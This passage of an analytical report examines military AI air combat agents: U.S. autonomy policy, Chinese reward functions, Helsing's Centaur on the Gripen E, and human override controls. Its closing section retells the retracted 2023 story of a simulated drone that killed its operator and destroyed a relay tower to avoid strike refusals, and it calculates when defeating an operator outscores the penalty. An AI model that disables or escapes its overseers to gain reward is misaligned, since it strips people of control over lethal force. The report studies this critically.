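These general practices do not establish the time limits, return plans or termination authority for the XQ-58A, the MQ-20 or the CCA prototypes, and the announcements of their flights mostly describe what the aircraft achieved.

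In war, enemy jamming will also break the link. If every CCA returned to base when it lost contact, jamming alone would defeat the whole fleet. Air forces therefore have a strong reason to let the aircraft continue its mission, and they then have to decide what it may attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software.

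The directive's 2023 text deals with disengagement in three places. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft may attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. A CCA that loses its link could therefore still attack a target its operator had selected, and the directive does not require it to fly home.

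The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, and it counts as operator-supervised if a person can watch and stop it. The category does not depend on how the aircraft flies, so a fighter that takes off, manoeuvres and dodges missiles without help is still semi-autonomous if a person picks every target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse these categories.

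The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover science and technology work either. Most of the X-62A and VENOM research therefore probably falls outside it. The switches in those cockpits come from flight-test safety practices, and the directive does not guarantee an equivalent on operational aircraft.

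Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, but that this requirement "doesn’t even exist". Horowitz is right about the text of the directive, which calls for appropriate judgment and does not ban weapons that select their own targets. A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon. TWZ reports that the Air Force still expects people to authorise lethal attacks by CCAs for the foreseeable future, but the service could change that position without violating the directive.

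The rules may also change. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Senate panel approved legislation that would define human judgment more closely. It would require systems to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, keep records of how they selected targets, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

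In a VENOM jet, the pilot's switch already provides manual control. In a CCA, manual control could mean that someone steers the aircraft by radio, which is impossible once the link fails. It could also mean only that an operator can order the aircraft home while the autopilot keeps flying it. The YFQ-42A would nominally have met this second standard on the day its autopilot crashed it.

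## Chinese air combat agents: published research and reported flights

Most public information about Chinese air combat agents comes from newspapers and academic journals. State media have reported on pilots who train against AI opponents in simulators, and one research team has described a fight between two real drones. Chinese academics also publish reward functions, unlike the companies whose agents flew the X-62A. But these functions are for simulated agents, and no source links them to the AI in the pilots' simulators or in the drone.

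### Pilots against an AI in the simulator

On 12 June 2021, the PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), reported that an experienced pilot had fought an AI-driven opponent in a simulator. Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* identifies the pilot as Fang Guoyu, who had won an air combat assessment exercise. Fang beat the AI at first and then found it harder to beat. Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights* adds that after Fang won one fight with skilful flying, the AI used the same tactics to shoot him down.

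Fang's brigade commander praised the AI's "errorless tactical decisions". The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*, which relies on the state-run Global Times, reports that the AI learned from data it gathered in each session and had been in use for "years".

This account fits more than one kind of program. Engineers could have used imitation learning, training a program on recordings of Fang's flights to do what Fang did in the same situations. They could also have added Fang's manoeuvre by hand to a rule-based opponent. The coverage does not include the AI's reward function, its inputs or a count of its wins.

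Heron's Falco trained only against other agents and discovered head-on gun attacks that pilots are not allowed to practise. An AI that learns from pilots' training flights would have few examples of such attacks and might never try one, so it would be a more realistic training partner but probably less surprising.

### A fight between two small drones

In early 2023, the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* described a flight test in which two small fixed-wing drones fought each other, one flown by an agent on board and the other by a person on the ground. The researchers worked at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute in Sichuan.

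The newspaper article is almost certainly based on *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The paper appeared in the journal the newspaper names, three days before the date the newspaper gives. Its contact author is Jiangtao Huang, whom the newspaper calls Huang Juntao.

The journal received the manuscript on 8 October 2022, and the newspaper reports that the flight took place before then. The drones therefore fought at least two months before ACE's agents first flew the X-62A, and about a year before the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The drones were much smaller and cheaper than the X-62A and had nobody aboard, so a crash would have done far less harm.

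The agent ran on a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer, and reportedly made 1,000 decisions per second, 20 times as many as Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN. That figure is probably how fast the computer could produce decisions. Small drones usually update their satellite position only about ten times a second, so most of those decisions would have used old position data. Some of the agent's data came from the ground, possibly including the opponent's position, which ACE's agents also received directly.

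Huang's team said that the agent's decision-making did not depend on a particular aircraft and that it could fly almost any PLA fighter. This could be true if the agent chose manoeuvres and an ordinary autopilot carried them out. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on a library of standard manoeuvres, which fits this design but does not establish that the agent used it. Even with this design, a fighter would need an autopilot that could fly those manoeuvres, and an agent trained on a small drone would not have been trained on a jet's speed or turning radius.

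The newspaper describes one fight. The person made the first move, but the agent got behind and stayed there. The person then dived to lure the agent into the ground, much as the F-16 pilot Banger had tried to do to Falco in simulation. The agent positioned itself to attack when the other drone pulled up, rather than following it down. The person also tried a rolling scissors, a series of turns meant to make a pursuer overshoot, but this also failed. After about 90 seconds, the team called off the fight because the person could not get away.

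This shows that an onboard agent could chase a manoeuvring aircraft outside a simulator, but it is very weak evidence that the agent was better than a human pilot. A single win is compatible with a true win rate as low as 5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, and the newspaper does not give the total number of fights. The person also flew by radio control, so they could not feel the aircraft move and probably had a poorer view than from a cockpit.

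Huang's team recognised that a crash could be costly and dangerous, but the newspaper does not mention a minimum altitude, a minimum separation or a way for someone to take over the agent's drone. The team could evidently end the fight, perhaps by switching off the agent, ordering it home or telling the human pilot to stop manoeuvring.

The team's next agent was supposed to learn during a real flight, with little or no support from the ground. It would be harder to test because its policy could change after the last safety check, so it would need independent limits like the X-62A's safety trips even more.

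The same centre had earlier simulated fights between a drone and a jet. The South China Morning Post reported that the centre's algorithm learned thousands of times faster than comparable American technology. That comparison means little unless both programs learned the same task in the same simulator, because a simpler task can take far less training.

### "No indication" of tests outside a simulator

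In May 2024, more than a year after the drone paper appeared, Copp wrote in an Associated Press article that China had AI but that there was "no indication it has found a way to run tests outside a simulator". Taken literally, this was wrong. The South China Morning Post, which had reported the drone fight, published Copp's article under the headline *US air force’s AI-powered F-16 jet comes up trumps in dogfight* and included the claim in its summary.

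Copp may have meant something narrower. The sentence about China follows a statement by the X-62A's operators that no other country has an AI jet like it, with software that learns in a simulator, flies the jet, and then learns from the flight data. A small drone does not contradict that statement. But Copp gives no source for the sentence about China, and a lack of public evidence would reveal little about what the PLA was doing in secret with full-size fighters.

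The narrower reading has some support in *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework*, an October 2025 review by engineers at the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The review says that most achievements of AI in aviation remain in the laboratory, without thorough validation in real flight, and that China's test equipment is now good enough to combine AI with flight testing. This reads more like a proposal for a Chinese equivalent of the X-62A than a description of an existing one.

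The review presents a modified J-10B/C fighter as China's core test aircraft. Its flight controls can imitate different generations of fighters, much as the X-62A's can, and it has been used to test combined radar and optical sensing. Neither function requires a learned agent, so the description does not establish that an agent has flown the jet.

The review also mentions Shenying-1, a simulation system from the Academy of Military Sciences. Its developers simulate battles of 32 aircraft against 32 to solve problems such as choosing among several targets, and plan to begin flight tests afterwards. ACE moved to a real aircraft sooner. The Chinese approach can produce more experience of large battles, but errors in the simulator may go unnoticed for longer.

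The review is a better source on what Chinese engineers want to build than on American tests. For example, it credits the X-62A's AI with four billion simulated training sessions, but Heron gave about that number for the individual training steps of a different agent, Falco.

Chen, a journalist in Beijing, has also written about "real-sky combat" between human-controlled and AI-controlled drones in China. Chen may mean the fight Huang's team described or other fights.

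### A reward function from an air force university

Academic papers reveal much more about the agents' objectives. *An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for simulated missile fights. Most of the team works at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an.

Each side flies a simulated F-16 with two missiles. The agent observes the position and velocity of both aircraft, two angles for each, and the relative positions of incoming missiles. It chooses one of five commands (search, lock on, attack, evade or disengage), then sets details such as speed, bank and whether to launch. It first learned to copy a scripted expert, then trained by self-play using the same reinforcement learning method as Heron.

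| Event or condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shooting down the opponent | +50 |
| Draw | −20 |
| Being shot down | −50 |
| Locking on to the opponent | +10 |
| Being locked on to | −10 |
| Launching a missile | −5 |
| Flying below 6,000 m or above 9,000 m | A penalty proportional to the distance outside the band |
| Missile approaching within 25 km | A penalty that doubles with every 5 km |
| Flying faster and higher than the opponent | A bonus |
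| Attack angle near 30 degrees | Up to +0.8 |
| Time | −0.01 for each second elapsed |

A kill and a loss count equally, as they did for Falco, but the penalty for a draw makes this agent even more willing to risk its aircraft. If p is its chance of winning and the alternative is a draw, fighting pays when

50p − 50(1 − p) > −20

which gives p > 0.3. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the agent does better on average by accepting a fight that it will lose two times out of three than by settling for a draw. As with Falco, such a rule could suit only a cheap uncrewed aircraft, and here only if holding the airspace mattered more than getting the aircraft back.

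The reward for locking on may also unintentionally encourage the agent to break and regain its lock repeatedly to collect points. The agent can switch its own radar on and off, and if every new lock earned the 10-point reward, five locks would be worth as much as a kill. Lv and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and they may have given the reward only once per fight.

The discount factor is 0.9 per step, so rewards lose value quickly the later they arrive. A launch brings an immediate penalty of 5, while a kill n steps later is worth 50 · 0.9ⁿ at launch. Even a missile certain to hit therefore offsets its penalty only if it arrives within 21 steps. A missile averaging one kilometre per second needs about 39 seconds to reach a jet 55 kilometres away and approaching at Mach 1.3. With one-second steps, that kill would be worth only 0.8 at launch.

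Lv and colleagues do not give the length of a step. If a step is much shorter than two seconds, the reward for a kill alone would teach the agent not to fire at long range. Copying an expert that does fire may have been important because it gives the agent a habit that the reward would not easily have produced.

The angle term also builds in a tactic. For an attack angle φ of less than 60 degrees, it equals

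0.8 · e^(−(|φ| − 30)² / 100)

This peaks at 30 degrees and is nearly zero at 0. If φ is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, as seems likely, the agent earns almost nothing for pointing straight at its target, whereas PHANG-MAN's shooters earned the most for doing so. The difference suits the weapons, because after launching a radar-guided missile, a pilot often turns partly away to slow the approach to the enemy's missiles while keeping the target in the radar's view. The simulated radar covers 60 degrees to either side, so a target at 30 degrees is well within view.

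### Limits in the simulation

Lv and colleagues write that both aircraft must stay between 6,000 and 9,000 metres (about 19,700 to 29,500 feet). The agent is only penalised for leaving this band, however, so it can still gain overall by diving out of it to escape a missile. They name the penalty term after dangerous flight, but the band's lower edge is 6,000 metres above the ground, and their stated reason for the band is to preserve a combat advantage.

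Speed and pitch have firmer limits. The agent cannot command a speed outside Mach 0.6 to 2.0 or a pitch angle outside −20 to 30 degrees. But such limits constrain the aircraft only through the agent's commands, so it can still overshoot them, as the X-62A did in the Guardrails tests.

The paper describes no penalty or hard rule for collisions or structural load. Collisions matter less when the aircraft mostly fight tens of kilometres apart. Structural load still matters because aircraft turn hard to evade missiles, though the simulator may limit it in a way the paper does not mention.

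The paper also describes no way for a person to stop the agent or approve a launch, so the agent as published decides on its own whether to fire. A simulation does not need such controls, and a PLA aircraft that carried the agent could still have them.

### A willingness to fly towards missiles

Lv and colleagues tested the agent in 120 fights against each of ten scripted opponents. It won more than 70 percent of its fights against six of them. It won only 63 percent against an opponent that patrolled at a distance and did not attack first, and an agent trained with an older method did better against that opponent.

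All ten opponents used the same rule framework as the expert the agent had learned to copy, so the results show that it could handle variations on a familiar style. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a human or an agent trained elsewhere.

The paper illustrates one fight in detail, though it does not single out any of the agent's tactics as odd. In that fight, the opponent locked on first and fired at 65 kilometres. The agent kept flying towards it. At 55 kilometres the opponent fired its second missile and the agent fired its first. At 45 kilometres the agent fired again, guided that missile for a while and turned away before the range fell to 30 kilometres. The agent escaped both of the opponent's missiles, and the opponent turned away too late.

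Flying on towards two missiles is consistent with a reward under which a 31 percent chance of winning is better than a draw. It may not have been reckless, because a missile fired from far away has less energy left when it nears its target. But the authors chose an example in which the agent won, which makes the decision to continue look better.

The agent also received the relative position of each incoming missile, whereas a real warning receiver mainly indicates the direction of a radar signal. Without knowing the missile's distance, a pilot would find it much harder to judge how long they could safely keep going.

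Other Chinese researchers are trying to predict an opponent's manoeuvres earlier. The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025) reports on a system that uses an infrared camera to track an enemy aircraft's control surfaces. A rudder moves before the aircraft turns, so the system could predict a manoeuvre slightly earlier than a system that tracks only the flight path.

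The idea is sound, but the claimed ability to detect movements of millimetres is doubtful at combat distances. An infrared camera with a ten-centimetre lens, working at a wavelength of four micrometres, blurs details smaller than about five centimetres at a range of one kilometre. Software can locate an edge somewhat more precisely, but hardly the 50 times more precisely needed to detect a one-millimetre movement on a manoeuvring jet. A large rudder deflection would be easier to see. The headline also greatly overstates what the system does, because it predicts an opponent's actions and does not fly an aircraft.

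### Agents that explain their choices

A pilot who knows what an agent intends can decide sooner whether to stop it. Chen reports that scientists in Xi'an have built an air combat AI that can explain its decisions and motives to people. The article is probably about *基于可解释性强化学习的空战机动决策方法*, a paper by Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an on choosing air combat manoeuvres with explainable reinforcement learning. The researchers argue that people find it hard to explain a learned agent's strategy, understand its intentions and trust its decisions.

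The same group has since extended its work to teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts flight into named manoeuvres by how speed, direction and altitude change. In level flight, for example, all three stay constant.

Such a label describes what the aircraft is doing but not why. It would still help a pilot whose uncrewed wingman is out of sight. An explanation of what the agent will do next would be more useful, especially in a head-on pass, where the flight path shows the agent's next move too late.

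However, a false explanation could be worse than none. If a separate program explains the policy, it may announce a turn that the policy does not make, and the pilot may wait for the turn. Engineers would need to compare the announced maneuvers with those the agent flies over many engagements, particularly the rare ones in which it does something dangerous.

### Who can stop the agent

Chinese researchers have noticed that their field often neglects the pilot's role. In *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) write that research on uncrewed air combat mainly assumes full autonomy. They found few studies in which a crewed aircraft exercises even limited supervision. Several of them work at the Air Force Engineering University, so this criticism comes from inside the PLA's research system. Their method plans paths with conventional search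 algorithms instead of a learned policy.

The 2025 flight-test review deals with human control more directly. It proposes a safety envelope to keep the test aircraft within limits on speed, altitude, load and airflow angle. It also proposes letting the aircraft switch between autonomous combat and manual control, with software managing its energy during the change.

That last feature is useful because a pilot who takes over a jet that is slow, low and pointing upwards has few options, and it helps if the software first restores some speed. But this takes time, and a pilot trying to avoid a collision needs the controls at once. A safe design would let the pilot skip the smooth transition, as the X-62A's single switch does.

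*Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* proposes human supervision as a temporary stage. For now, the AI would lead decisions under a person's supervision while engineers gradually check its reliability. The eventual aim is autonomous combat "without human intervention". This is a proposal by test engineers, not a statement of PLA policy, and it does not mean that an operational Chinese aircraft would lack an off switch.

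## The Gripen E flights with Helsing's Centaur and other national programmes

In May and June 2025, an agent called Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in practice missile fights over the Baltic Sea. Helsing, a German defence company, developed the agent, and Saab, which builds the Gripen, installed it. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the flights under Project Beyond, part of its studies for a future fighter. These are probably the best-documented flights of a combat agent outside the United States and China, but almost everything public about them comes from Helsing and Saab, which both hope to sell the technology. Saab also owns 5 percent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*.

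### Three flights over the Baltic

Saab (2025) announced three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. Helsing (2025) gives the same two dates, so the second flight was probably also on 28 May, as Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports.

Some press accounts differ. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) dates all three flights to 28 May. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports that the first two were "via a simulator". Saab mentions a real opponent, a crewed Gripen D, only for the third flight. The most likely explanation is that a real Gripen E fought computer-generated opponents in the first two and Shephard Media misunderstood this.

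On the third flight, the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angles between the aircraft. Centaur tracked the Gripen D with the jet's own sensors. According to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), an airborne early-warning aircraft also gave both sides targeting data, which the team cut off in some runs. The agent lost only information in these runs, which Army Recognition describes as disabling command and control links. The pilot was aboard throughout, so the runs did not test what happens when people lose control of the aircraft.

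The Gripen E flights tested sensing more realistically than the American dogfights of 2023, in which the two aircraft exchanged data directly. The X-62A first flew intercepts with a real infrared sensor ten months after the Gripen flights. Saab has not published how well Centaur tracked its opponent without outside help, or whether it ever lost track.

Executives told Sprenger (2025), a Defense News editor, that an AI had never been in charge of such manoeuvres in the real world. The claim is true only in a narrow sense, because the X-62A's agents had already fought computer-generated opponents beyond visual range in December 2022.

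Neither Saab nor Helsing has released a score. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and one of the test pilots, told journalists that "it is not a given who will win", Business Standard reports. Both statements are of little use without the number of engagements and their outcomes.

### Who decided to fire

Felstead lists Centaur's inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and command-and-control tasks. Its outputs cover manoeuvring, communication with other aircraft, and the use of weapons. The design therefore allows the agent to fire, but in the 2025 flights Centaur flew the jet into position and advised the pilot when to shoot, and the pilot decided whether to launch a simulated missile.

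Saab writes that Centaur "cued" the pilot, while Helsing calls this advice "fire commands". Shephard Media reports that a pilot followed the agent's commands, which could mean that a person also flew the aircraft, but Helsing states that Centaur had "full machine control".

If two jets approach each other at a combined 1,000 knots, the gap between them shrinks by 1.4 nautical miles while a pilot spends five seconds deciding whether to fire a missile. That matters little when they are 30 nautical miles apart. Neither company reports how long the pilots took to decide, or whether they ever refused to fire.

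A pilot's delay or refusal to fire could also disrupt the agent's tactics. During training, Centaur presumably launched its simulated missiles itself, without delay. Pilots often turn partly away after a launch, and an agent that has learned to do the same might start turning right after cueing the pilot to fire. If it turned at five degrees per second and the pilot took five seconds to fire, the aircraft would be 25 degrees off course at launch. Engineers could prepare the agent by adding random delays and refusals to its training, but the companies do not say whether they did.

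None of the agents with a published design received anything like Centaur's rules of engagement as an input. These rules could let a commander change what Centaur may do without retraining it. However, the agent would learn to ignore them if training rewarded forbidden kills as much as permitted ones. It is safer to have something outside the network block the shot, as the pilot did on the Gripen.

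### An agent on a standard fighter

Changing a fighter's software is usually slow because engineers have to check that new code does not interfere with the code that keeps the aircraft flying. On the Gripen E, Saab separated this flight-critical software from the mission software, which handles jobs such as sensors and tactics. Donald (2025), in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*, explains that engineers can therefore add mission software without expensive and time-consuming clearance tests.

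Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, told reporters that the real work began in April 2025 and that the Gripen E took off with Centaur eight weeks later. The first American F-16 modified under VENOM flew about two years after work began, though that project also had to add new hardware to an older aircraft.

Centaur is separate from the flight controls but connected to them. Johan Segertoft, head of Saab's Gripen business, said that it ran "in the heart of the avionics platform" and communicated with the flight control systems. The flight control software carries out Centaur's commands and can reject a turn that would overload the airframe. The separation is meant to keep a fault in the agent from corrupting that software.

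Like the X-62A's safety trips, however, such checks do little to prevent a collision. Protection against collisions, or against leaving the planned airspace, must have come from the pilot, the flight plan or limits that Saab has not described. This protection matters more on the Gripen because Saab advertises that the jet can fly with the agent outside military test ranges, and Army Recognition reports that the flights took place in civil airspace.

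Segertoft also said the jet was "not a test aircraft", but Jennings calls it a testbed in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*. Both may be right if Saab used one of its own trial jets with the standard software. In that case, the flights support Saab's claim that a production Gripen can carry an agent, although no air force squadron had flown with one.

### One pilot with several jobs

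Helsing states that a safety pilot could take back control from Centaur at any time. Nordic Defence Sector reports that this pilot was aboard the aircraft Centaur was flying. The Gripen E has only one seat, so the same person switched the agent on, judged its advice about firing and stood ready to take over. On the X-62A, the safety pilot in the back seat could concentrate on watching.

Segertoft told reporters that an agent gives the pilot "a lot of free brain power" for other tasks. This is a large part of the attraction for an air force, but a pilot who is busy with other tasks will watch the agent less closely. The test pilots knew they were there to watch a new agent, so their flights provide little evidence about how quickly an ordinary pilot would step in.

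The companies do not describe the switch or say whether moving the stick is enough to disengage the agent. According to Army Recognition, Wandt reported that Centaur used the jet's full range of speeds and manoeuvres without exceeding limits or "causing disconnects". This suggests that the Gripen can disconnect an agent automatically, much like the X-62A's safety trips.

If so, Wandt's remark is more informative than the official American statements, which cover pilots' interventions but not automatic trips. But the remark is a reporter's paraphrase, and Wandt may have meant only the flight he was on. Three flights are also too few to show that disconnects are rare.

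### What Centaur learned from

Centaur learned by reinforcement learning and self-play, as Heron's Falco had. Neither Helsing nor Saab has published Centaur's reward function. Helsing writes that the agent "engages adversaries as well as evades threats", which describes the task but not how much weight the reward gives each part.

Sprenger also reports that executives said Centaur avoided flight paths that could have led to a more dangerous fight at close range. Falco, by contrast, flew straight at its opponent. Centaur may have kept its distance because Helsing penalised closeness, or because agents that came close lost too often in training.

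The most useful detail would be how much losing the aircraft counted compared with shooting down the opponent, since Falco's equal weighting of the two would be a poor rule for a crewed jet.

The companies have disclosed more about the amount of training. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that the agent on the third flight had the equivalent of 50 pilot years of experience, acquired in a few hours. Army Recognition reports a total of over 500,000 simulated flight hours.

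| Agent | Figure its developers gave | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Falco, 2020 | 31 years | 270,000 hours, flying nonstop |
| Centaur, third flight | 50 pilot years | 440,000 hours nonstop, or 10,000 at 200 hours a year |
| Centaur, total | Over 500,000 hours | 57 years, flying nonstop |
| Saab's own agents, 2026 | Millions of hours | Over 200 years, flying nonstop |

The two figures for Centaur are consistent if Bordes meant 50 years of nonstop flying. In that case, "pilot years" is a misleading unit, because no pilot flies nonstop. A pilot who flies 200 hours a year would need 2,500 years to reach 500,000 hours.

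The speed is plausible, because a computer could simulate 440,000 flight hours in five hours by running 5,000 simulations at once, each about 18 times faster than real time. But Centaur had only about 60 percent more simulated flight hours than Falco had five years earlier, and the hours do not measure how realistic either simulator was.

More practice also cannot correct an error in the simulator. If simulated missiles turn too well, for example, an agent with a million hours of training will exploit the error more skilfully than one with a thousand.

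### Feinted missile shots

Wandt described Centaur as both predictable and creative. The clearest public example of its behaviour is that it sometimes feinted missile shots before re-engaging, as human pilots do. This example again comes from Army Recognition's paraphrase, which does not explain how the agent made a shot look real.

An agent could learn such a bluff without being programmed to. Suppose an aircraft loses 100 points if it is hit and 10 points of position if it turns away, which always defeats the missile. If q is the chance that an apparent shot is real, ignoring it loses 100q points on average, so the opponent should turn away whenever q is above 0.1. The agent can therefore bluff almost nine times out of ten before its opponent does better by ignoring it, and every successful bluff gains position without using a missile. Self-play, in which each agent fights copies that have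 learned to turn away from missiles, could easily produce this behaviour. The numbers are only an illustration, and Helsing has not explained how Centaur came to feint.

A bluff that works on copies of the agent may fail against a human opponent, who may not notice the signal or may know that the agent bluffs. The companies have not reported how the Gripen D's pilot responded.

The feints are also a problem for the pilot aboard. When an agent sets up a shot and then breaks off, it may be feinting, have found a better option or have malfunctioned, and the pilot may not be able to tell which. The pilot also needs to know which approaches are real to judge when to fire. A display that showed feints in advance would help, but neither company mentions one.

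### Saab's own agents

Saab planned more Centaur flights for the rest of 2025. Nilsson suggested that two Gripens with agents might next fight two crewed aircraft in a simulation. Few public records cover these plans. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the companies are still developing Centaur, but gives no results from later flights.

The article's main news is that Saab has also built its own agents and flown them on the Gripen E for about two years, which would put the first of these flights in late 2024, before Centaur's. The early agents may only have given advice, since the tasks AIN lists include assessing an area and judging the damage from an attack. By November 2026, Saab's agents had also controlled the aircraft. Sällström's *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* (2026) and Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*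 (2026) both report this from Saab's announcement, in which Saab did not specify whether the opponents were real.

Halldale reports that the agents learn in simulation as Saab evaluates their actions against "defined objectives", and that Saab has built in safety and control "from the outset". Saab does not disclose the objectives or the safety measures.

Nilsson told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the only remaining constraint was the customer's ability to absorb them, which could take "months, or single digits of years". This is a strong claim without published pass marks. Shield AI at least named a minimum separation, a minimum altitude and the win rates it expected before its agent flew on the X-62A.

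Saab also has access to a new computer in Linköping with 1,152 Nvidia processors. AIN reports that the computer can simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the time an older system took to simulate it 1,200 times. That is more than 800,000 times faster, so the comparison is probably between the whole new installation and a very small part of an old one.

Saab wants to combine reinforcement learning with large language models, which would help an agent respond to events across a wider area. AIN does not explain how Saab would divide the work between the two. If a language model set the aims of a fight, knowing the flying agent's reward would no longer be enough to predict what the aircraft would try to do.

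### Germany's CA-1: Centaur without a pilot

Helsing also intends Centaur to fly the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet of three to five tons. Breaking Defense's *Germany's Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* (2025) reports that the company aims to have the jet in service in 2029. The first test flight should take place in 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026).

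In September 2026, Helsing showed a simulated CA-1 to Germany's digital minister. Centaur beat two former military pilots, one of them a longtime test pilot, several times each. The news agency does not give the total number of fights, so the pilots may have won some. The simulator's rules are not public, and Falco's 5–0 win in 2020 depended heavily on such rules.

Robert Fink, Helsing's technology chief, said that the company now trains the agent in artificially generated environments where users can choose the terrain, weather and visibility. Helsing therefore does not have to record every situation in the real world. The change could make Centaur more robust, provided that the generated environments resemble the places where the jet will fly. Varied training was meant to do the same for Lockheed Martin's missile-evading agents.

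On the Gripen, the pilot could reject a shot or take over the aircraft. The CA-1 has nobody aboard to do either, and Centaur's design already includes the use of weapons. An operator elsewhere could approve each shot by radio, or Helsing could let the agent fire within limits set before take-off. The public accounts of the CA-1 do not establish which option Helsing intends to use, or what the jet would do if it lost contact.

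Helsing's managers said at the September demonstration that the company's AI cannot break out of its limited military environment or damage outside computer systems. That may reassure people worried about hacking, but an agent confined to the jet's own computers can still fly the jet where its operator does not want it to go.

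## The 2023 rogue drone story and whether trained agents had reason to resist interruption

An uncrewed jet might ignore its operator because of a fault, or because ignoring the operator earned it more reward in training. The best-known example of the second comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave in London in May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater reported it in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference.

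In Hamilton's account, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites and earned none when the operator refused a strike. It killed the operator, who was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then subtracted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

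The drone in the story attacked ground targets, not other aircraft. People may have connected it with the dogfighting agents because Hamilton also worked on those agents, including the VENOM F-16s.

### The correction

On 2 June 2023, the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. He told the Society that "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who denied that the service had run any such simulation.

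The correction does not fit well with the talk, in which Hamilton said "we were training it in simulation" and described two rounds of training. Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from, or verify which simulations the Air Force and its partners had run (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* pointed out that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base. But none of these reports gives a date, a programme or a second witness, and Hamilton has withdrawn the story, so it is not evidence that any agent turned on its operator.

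Informed people disagreed about whether an agent could behave this way. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) that the incident could not have happened as described. Scharre told DefenseScoop that learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on a controller. He said they more often take instructions literally or exploit the reward, like a Tetris program that paused the game before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

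Scharre's distinction is correct but not very reassuring. An agent that destroys a tower because the tower lowers its score is also exploiting its reward, which requires no hostility or deep understanding.

### When preventing a stop pays

Suppose each destroyed site is worth K points, the operator refuses a fraction q of the N remaining sites, and attacking the operator costs a penalty P. If the drone can then attack every site, killing the operator pays when

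qNK > P

If 30 sites remain at 10 points each and the operator refuses one strike in five, the drone loses 60 points to refusals. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator is too small to prevent the attack. A 100-point penalty is enough here, but not on a mission with 60 sites, where the drone would lose 120 points to refusals. In the story, destroying the tower carried no penalty, so the drone would gain all 60 points in the 30-site case by destroying it.

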